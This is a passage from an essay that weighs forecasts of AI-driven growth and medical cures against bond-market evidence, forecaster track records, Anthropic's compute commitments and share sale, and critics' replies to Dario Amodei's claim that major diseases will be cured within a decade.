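A yield of 2.91% also doesn't rule out a small chance of explosive growth. If growth were to jump from 2% to 20% five years from now, interest rates would be 18 percentage points higher in the second half of a ten-year bond's life, or nine points higher on average over the full ten years. If investors saw a 10% chance of this, it would add a little under one point to the yield, about as much as yields actually rose.

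Economists have tested the theory in two ways. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish compared countries and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. They also noted that a serious risk of human extinction would raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they don't expect to survive. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the theory, this means investors either expected less growth after seeing the new models or worried less about extreme outcomes. Neither explanation fits the idea that each release convinced investors that explosive growth was coming.

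### Why the bond market is a rough guide

Interest rates rise for many reasons. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was in real rates, so fear of inflation explains little of it directly. But real rates also depend on the central bank. In three models, the short-term rates that investors expect account for much of the year's increase in yields (EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026)). Most economists at the large banks expected two or three more rate rises within four months.

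Heavy borrowing is another possible cause. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that real borrowing costs reached their highest level in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits instead, noting in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November.

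Brooks meant this as evidence against the theory that AI companies' borrowing had pushed yields up, but it also makes it less likely that hopes of AI-driven growth had pushed them up. The evidence is not decisive, because investors were worried about data-centre permits and regulation, which might delay AI without changing what they expect from it by 2036. By the end of November, investors were worried about slower growth, according to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026). Real yields were still close to 3%, so optimism about growth is probably not the main reason they were high.

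Low rates can also be a poor guide to expected growth. In 2021 the same kind of bond yielded about −1%. With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, that would mean investors expected consumption to shrink by 2% a year for a decade, which hardly anyone did. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates even if they expect the economy to boom.

The effect of a boom on interest rates also depends on who benefits. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, says in the bank's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) that the underlying real rate depends more on growth in consumption than on growth in output. The technology sector produces about 15% of American output but accounts for 7% of consumption, so a boom there may affect rates less than a boom of the same size elsewhere.

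The market argument hardly works for medicine. People who expected to live to 150 would have to save for a much longer old age, which would push interest rates down. Bond yields might therefore not rise even if investors fully believed Amodei's medical forecast. Cowen's argument is strong against imminent growth of 20% a year, but it is not evidence against a cure for Alzheimer's.

The formula also creates a problem for Cowen's claim, made in May 2026, that growth of 2.5% would bring the $39 trillion American public debt down to a manageable level relative to the economy. If interest rates rise by as much as expected growth does, the government's higher interest bill will eventually cancel out the benefit of faster growth.

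### Who has been right so far?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts against what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

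| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

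The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, but OpenAI's proof came in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found, however, that the median forecasts for 2025 in another survey were close on most tests. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their only large error was on a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low. The forecasts that Todd checked were made further in advance, so faster progress had more time to add up.

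Todd's findings are hard to apply to Amodei's forecast because they concern predictions about AI itself. Researchers can run a new model on a mathematics test within days of building it, and a company can double its revenue without improving anyone's health, but testing a treatment means waiting to see whether patients recover. If predictions about medicine also took up to three times as long as company leaders said, Amodei's 5 to 10 years would become 15 to 30 at worst, which would still be very fast.

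Some people who forecast AI well have also been worse at predicting the rest of the world. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions held up well, including chatbots that develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. For example, Kokotajlo expected a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split between ideological camps. Cures depend partly on regulators, hospitals and governments, so forecasts of them are closer to the political and cultural predictions that went wrong.

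Cautious forecasts about the economy have been right so far. In 2025, Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and it has not. By the end of that year, AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks, slightly more than the 4% most had expected.

Cowen and Amodei both expected AI to improve quickly, so benchmark scores can't show which of them is right. Todd's results are a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but the two men disagree about what happens after it arrives.

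A better test would be a forecast of something patients care about, such as the American cancer death rate ten years after powerful AI arrives. If the rate keeps falling by 2% a year, it will be 18% lower by then. Amodei thinks it could be 95% lower.

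## What developers said later, and what their spending implies

Bond prices combine the guesses of millions of investors, most of whom know little about AI. Anthropic's orders for computing power are a more direct guide to what Amodei believes, because the company has to pay for them even if he is wrong.

### Why Anthropic did not order a trillion dollars of computing power

In the February 2026 interview, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power. Patel reasoned that if a country of geniuses was only a few years away, its work would be worth trillions of dollars, so a company that believed this should want the biggest data centres it could get.

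Amodei answered that he was surer about the technology than about when it would bring in revenue. He gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and had a hunch, at roughly 50/50 odds, that it would arrive in one to three years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one to five years after that. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to order them before it knows when the revenue will come.

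His example starts from Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026. If revenue grew tenfold every year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. In the example, the company counts on this growth and orders $1 trillion of computing power a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. The table compares that order with one for $300 billion a year, the smaller figure Amodei mentioned when Patel pressed him.

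| Growth in revenue | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Left after paying $1 trillion | Left after paying $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | $1,000 billion | $0 | $700 billion |
| Ninefold in both years | $810 billion | −$190 billion | $510 billion |
| Fivefold in both years | $250 billion | −$750 billion | −$50 billion |
| Tenfold in 2026, then none for a year | $100 billion | −$900 billion | −$200 billion |

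The last column is optimistic for the good years, since a company with less computing power might have to turn customers away. Still, investors might cover the losses from the smaller order, while the larger one could bankrupt the company even if revenue grew ninefold. Amodei said that at $800 billion of revenue, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

A company could reasonably stop short of $1 trillion even without the threat of bankruptcy. In another of Amodei's examples, every dollar of computing power that serves customers brings in three dollars of revenue. An extra dollar of it therefore gains two dollars if customers want it and loses one if they don't. If *p* is the chance that they want it, buying it pays only when

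2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3.

Amodei thought powerful AI might take up to three years to arrive and revenue might take several more years to follow. Based on his own estimates, the chance of needing $1 trillion of computing power by the end of 2027 could easily be below one third.

Patel objected that the geniuses would not have to wait for slow customers, because they could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei agreed that more computing power would bring some gain, but thought it small compared with the risk. If a model's quality rises with the logarithm of the computing power behind it, raising spending from $300 billion to $1 trillion brings only about half the improvement of a tenfold increase. In the terms of his 2024 essay, Amodei was estimating the marginal returns to intelligence, and he judged that the last $700 billion was not worth spending.

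None of this contradicts Amodei's medical forecast. A data centre that opens at the end of 2027 has to start earning then, but he expects the medical advances to take 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He could be certain that cancer will be gone by 2036 and still refuse to risk the company on revenue in 2028. Anthropic might not earn much from a cure anyway. Amodei told Patel that he did not know how AI companies and drug companies would share the income, and that patients would receive benefits worth far more than they paid.

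His caution shows that he takes delays seriously. He gave cures as an example of why revenue might arrive late. He disagrees with the economists about how long the delays will last, but he has planned Anthropic's finances to allow for delays.

He also told Patel he had almost no doubt that AI could do programming, where a computer can check the result. He was slightly less certain about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR. His compressed 21st century depends on many discoveries like CRISPR.

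### What Anthropic did order

Anthropic's growth since February suggests that Amodei was right not to order more computing power. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Another quarter of such growth would bring revenue to an annual rate of about $97 billion by the end of the year, close to the $100 billion in Amodei's example. But growth of 45% a quarter is only 4.4-fold a year, which would bring annual revenue to about $430 billion by late 2027, less than half of what the company would have needed to pay for $1 trillion of computing power.

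Anthropic has nonetheless committed itself to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It must pay much of this even if its customers use little, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. The larger figure is about 11 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand.

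Such contracts are strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect demand for AI to keep growing fast, but much weaker evidence that they expect cures, because about 80% of the company's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use for tasks such as programming and accounting. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. Most of its computing budget is therefore a bet on better AI, which might be very profitable even if medicine hardly changed.

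Anthropic's direct spending on biology is a better sign of what it expects there. It opened a biology research laboratory in September 2026 (Deutscher 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). By late October it had research partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines and had started its own drug programmes, some for rare childhood diseases such as forms of muscular dystrophy (Ramesh 2026, *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*). Most of this work has not reached human testing. The company evidently thinks AI can help find drugs, and few economists dispute that.

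### The cliché about curing cancer

On 15 August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people think it is deceptive (quoted in Willison 2026). He was responding to people who blamed his warnings for the public's dislike of AI and wanted Anthropic to run a cheerful marketing campaign. He thought the real problem was that people had distrusted companies and governments for decades, and that changing their minds would take "actually curing cancer" rather than advertising.

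Amodei criticised the slogan without withdrawing the prediction. But he wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he saw "early glimmers" of incredible results in biology and vowed not to make empty promises before there were real accomplishments.

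Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Four days before the post, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was telling potential investors that its work in health and biology would improve public opinion of AI (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*). The post fitted this pitch, although its admission that AI companies have not delivered was unlikely to attract investors.

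Some readers doubted that cures would win people over. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, reports that an OpenAI employee replied that drug companies constantly produce advances and are still among the least trusted businesses. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that people fear losing their agency and purpose, which a cancer drug would not restore. Both objections concern trust in AI and would apply even if the cures arrived on time.

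### "Relics of the past"

Three months later, Amodei made his boldest public prediction about medicine so far. Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November with a 42-minute investor video, in which he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He added that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

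Anthropic's seven founders had been more careful in a letter to investors, which the company published with its prospectus in October. They wrote that AI would greatly accelerate biology and medicine, "potentially curing" several major diseases, and that it could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" if people managed it well. Turner (2026) quotes both passages in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*.

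| | Amodei's essay, October 2024 | Founders' letter, October 2026 | Investor video, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The arrival of powerful AI | AI that people manage well | The day he spoke |
| Time needed | 5 to 10 years | Cures "within reach" | Less than a decade |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more | "Potentially" cured | A relic of the past |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Not among the diseases listed | A relic of the past |

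In the video, Amodei dropped the condition that powerful AI has to arrive first. His phrase "if we do this right" referred to the age of miracles, which he mentioned in a separate sentence from the deadline. He may have left the condition out because he considered it nearly met. If powerful AI arrived in 2026, the essay's deadline and the video's would be almost the same. If it arrived in early 2029, the end of the range he gave Patel, the video's deadline would leave less than eight years for the medical progress. That is within the essay's range but rules out the slower part.

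The new wording makes his claim easier to test because the video's deadline, unlike the essay's, is a fixed date, November 2036. "Relics of the past" also sounds like a stronger claim than a 95% fall in cancer deaths, which would still leave about 30,000 a year in the United States.

Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so lawyers may be responsible for some of the letter's caution. Amodei was speaking more loosely in the video, and he did say "I think". Still, while selling shares in November, he made the sort of promise he had called a cliché in August, and he gave a date for it.

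### Replies from doctors and drug companies

Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years, according to Constantin. Lauterbach is a physician who has also been a professor of health economics, so he is the closest to an economist among these critics. Eric Topol, a cardiologist, also called the deadline impossible, although he described himself as very optimistic about AI in health care. He considers himself a Hassabis "superfan" (The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*).

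In the most useful reply, Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote that Amodei's forecast would be amazing but was not likely, because biology is still "largely a blank page" and randomised trials in people are "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. He expected AI to bring steady, incremental progress. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects this and other replies.

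AI might remove one of Ricks's two reasons, the limited understanding of biology, and Amodei's case for powerful AI is largely that it would. The other reason, the length of trials, is an example of the weak links economists describe, and a better understanding of biology would only partly solve that problem.

Other critics focused on trials. Rod Wong, a physician who expects AI to make drug development much faster, pointed out that companies still can't skip mouse experiments, manufacturing or meetings with the FDA. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company that develops cancer treatments, wrote that a drug entering trials today will reach patients in the 2030s.

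Kirchuk's point doesn't quite rule out Amodei's deadline, since November 2036 is in the 2030s too. The deadline depends on when the drugs enter trials:

| Pace of testing and review | Latest date for the first volunteer, if approval is to come by November 2036 |
|---|---|
| Industry average (10.5 years) | May 2026 |
| Rentosertib's planned pace (8 years 10 months) | January 2028 |
| Amodei's estimate for very good drugs (about 1 year) | November 2035 |

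At the average pace, a drug would have had to be in trials six months before Amodei spoke to meet the deadline. AI would have just over a year to find new drugs and get them through animal tests if trials went at rentosertib's pace. Amodei's forecast for these four groups of diseases therefore depends on much shorter trials, unless the cures are among the drugs that companies are testing now. After approval, patients would still need time to get the drugs and recover.

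As an example of how AI already saves time on trials, Anthropic's founders wrote that it can cut the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes". If this saved three months in each of the three phases, testing and review would take nine years and nine months instead of ten and a half years, which is a useful saving but only 7% of the total.

Kirchuk suggested the more realistic goal of turning advanced cancer into a chronic disease, like HIV. This could greatly reduce deaths without reducing the number of cases. It would also lengthen later trials that measure survival.

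Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said that Vertex had tested about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Ramesh reports that Leiden's verdict, "complete BS", was about a claim that AI could cure 90% of diseases within seven years, though some newspapers presented it as a reply to Amodei. His test is evidence about how well AI designs drugs, not about how long trials take. Rentosertib's early results suggest that at least one AI company can do better, though the drug has yet to pass Phase III.

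Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, compared Amodei with Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, whom a jury convicted of fraud. The comparison is unfair because Holmes misled investors about what her machines could already do, whereas Amodei made a prediction, however reckless.

### Interests on both sides

Everyone in this argument except perhaps Lauterbach has something to gain. According to Singh (2026), in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*, Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November in an $81 billion share sale. Its share price depends heavily on what investors think AI will do, and it also hopes to make money from drug discovery (CBS News, *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*). Lilly and Vertex sell drugs that real cures would replace, and they can charge more if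 people believe drugs are hard to develop. Marcus writes a newsletter for readers who are sceptical of AI.

These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show who is right. Lilly would also be one of the first to profit if AI shortened trials, so Ricks had a motive to sound more hopeful than he did, and his caution deserves some extra weight. So does Amodei's admission in August that AI companies had not delivered, because it was awkward for a company about to sell shares.

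### Amodei after the share sale

Amodei came closest to answering his critics in remarks that Anthropic shared after the listing, but he doesn't seem to have named any of them. He said that "at this point, all we have are early results" and that experiments and clinical trials "will still take time", though AI could greatly speed them up. He repeated that sufficiently powerful AI, working with people, could fit a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade (Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*).

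This is close to the 2024 essay. Amodei again made the prediction conditional on powerful AI, and he explicitly included the delay from trials. He also promised to take as long as necessary to make Anthropic's systems safe, whatever the commercial pressure. If that delays powerful AI, it will also delay the cures, and the video's deadline doesn't allow for this.

He said the subject matters to him because his father died of a disease for which a treatment became available only a few years later. Economists who want faster trials could cite the same story, because patients lose those years whether the delay is in the laboratory or in testing.

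### Hassabis, Altman and Clark

Hassabis has conceded part of the economists' argument without changing his forecast. In a talk at the Indian Institute of Science, he repeated his forecast of drugs in months or weeks, but also said that predicting protein structures is only one part of the job, Ramesh reports. Researchers still have to find out whether a compound works, has the right properties and avoids harmful side effects. Isomorphic, the drug company he runs, hopes to predict more of this by computer, so he has a commercial reason to believe this is possible. For now, researchers still have to test a drug in people to be sure about its side effects in people.

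Altman discussed science with Cowen in public in October 2025. He thought GPT-5 showed the first small signs of AI doing new science, and that GPT-6 might really be able to do it. That now looks like a good prediction in mathematics and theoretical physics. Cowen asked what the head of a laboratory should do on the morning GPT-6 arrived. Altman suggested typing in the questions the laboratory was stuck on, and said the researchers might get back an idea or a particular experiment to run. This is useful advice, but they would still have to wait for the result of any experiment.

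Altman was closer to Cowen on institutions than his own essays suggest. He expected AI to be good enough to make most of a company's decisions before long, but thought people might take much longer to feel comfortable with that. He said people may want a human doctor even when the AI doctor is better. These views were inconvenient for him because OpenAI sells AI to companies and hospitals.

Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, went further when he talked to Cowen in May 2025. He said his pessimistic forecast for economic growth with AI was about 3% a year and his optimistic one about 5%. He expected a small part of the economy to grow extremely fast while large parts of it, such as health care, adopted AI slowly. This is essentially Cowen's argument about the slow half of the economy, and Clark applied it to health care, the sector that Amodei's medical forecast depends on.

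Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that AI might bring growth of 10 to 20% a year. He worried that growth might reach 50% in Silicon Valley while places with few connections to it grew little faster than they do now. Clark's 2025 forecast was closer to Cowen's 2.5% than to that of Amodei, the chief executive of Clark's own company. Clark may have raised his forecast since then, as AI has improved a great deal.
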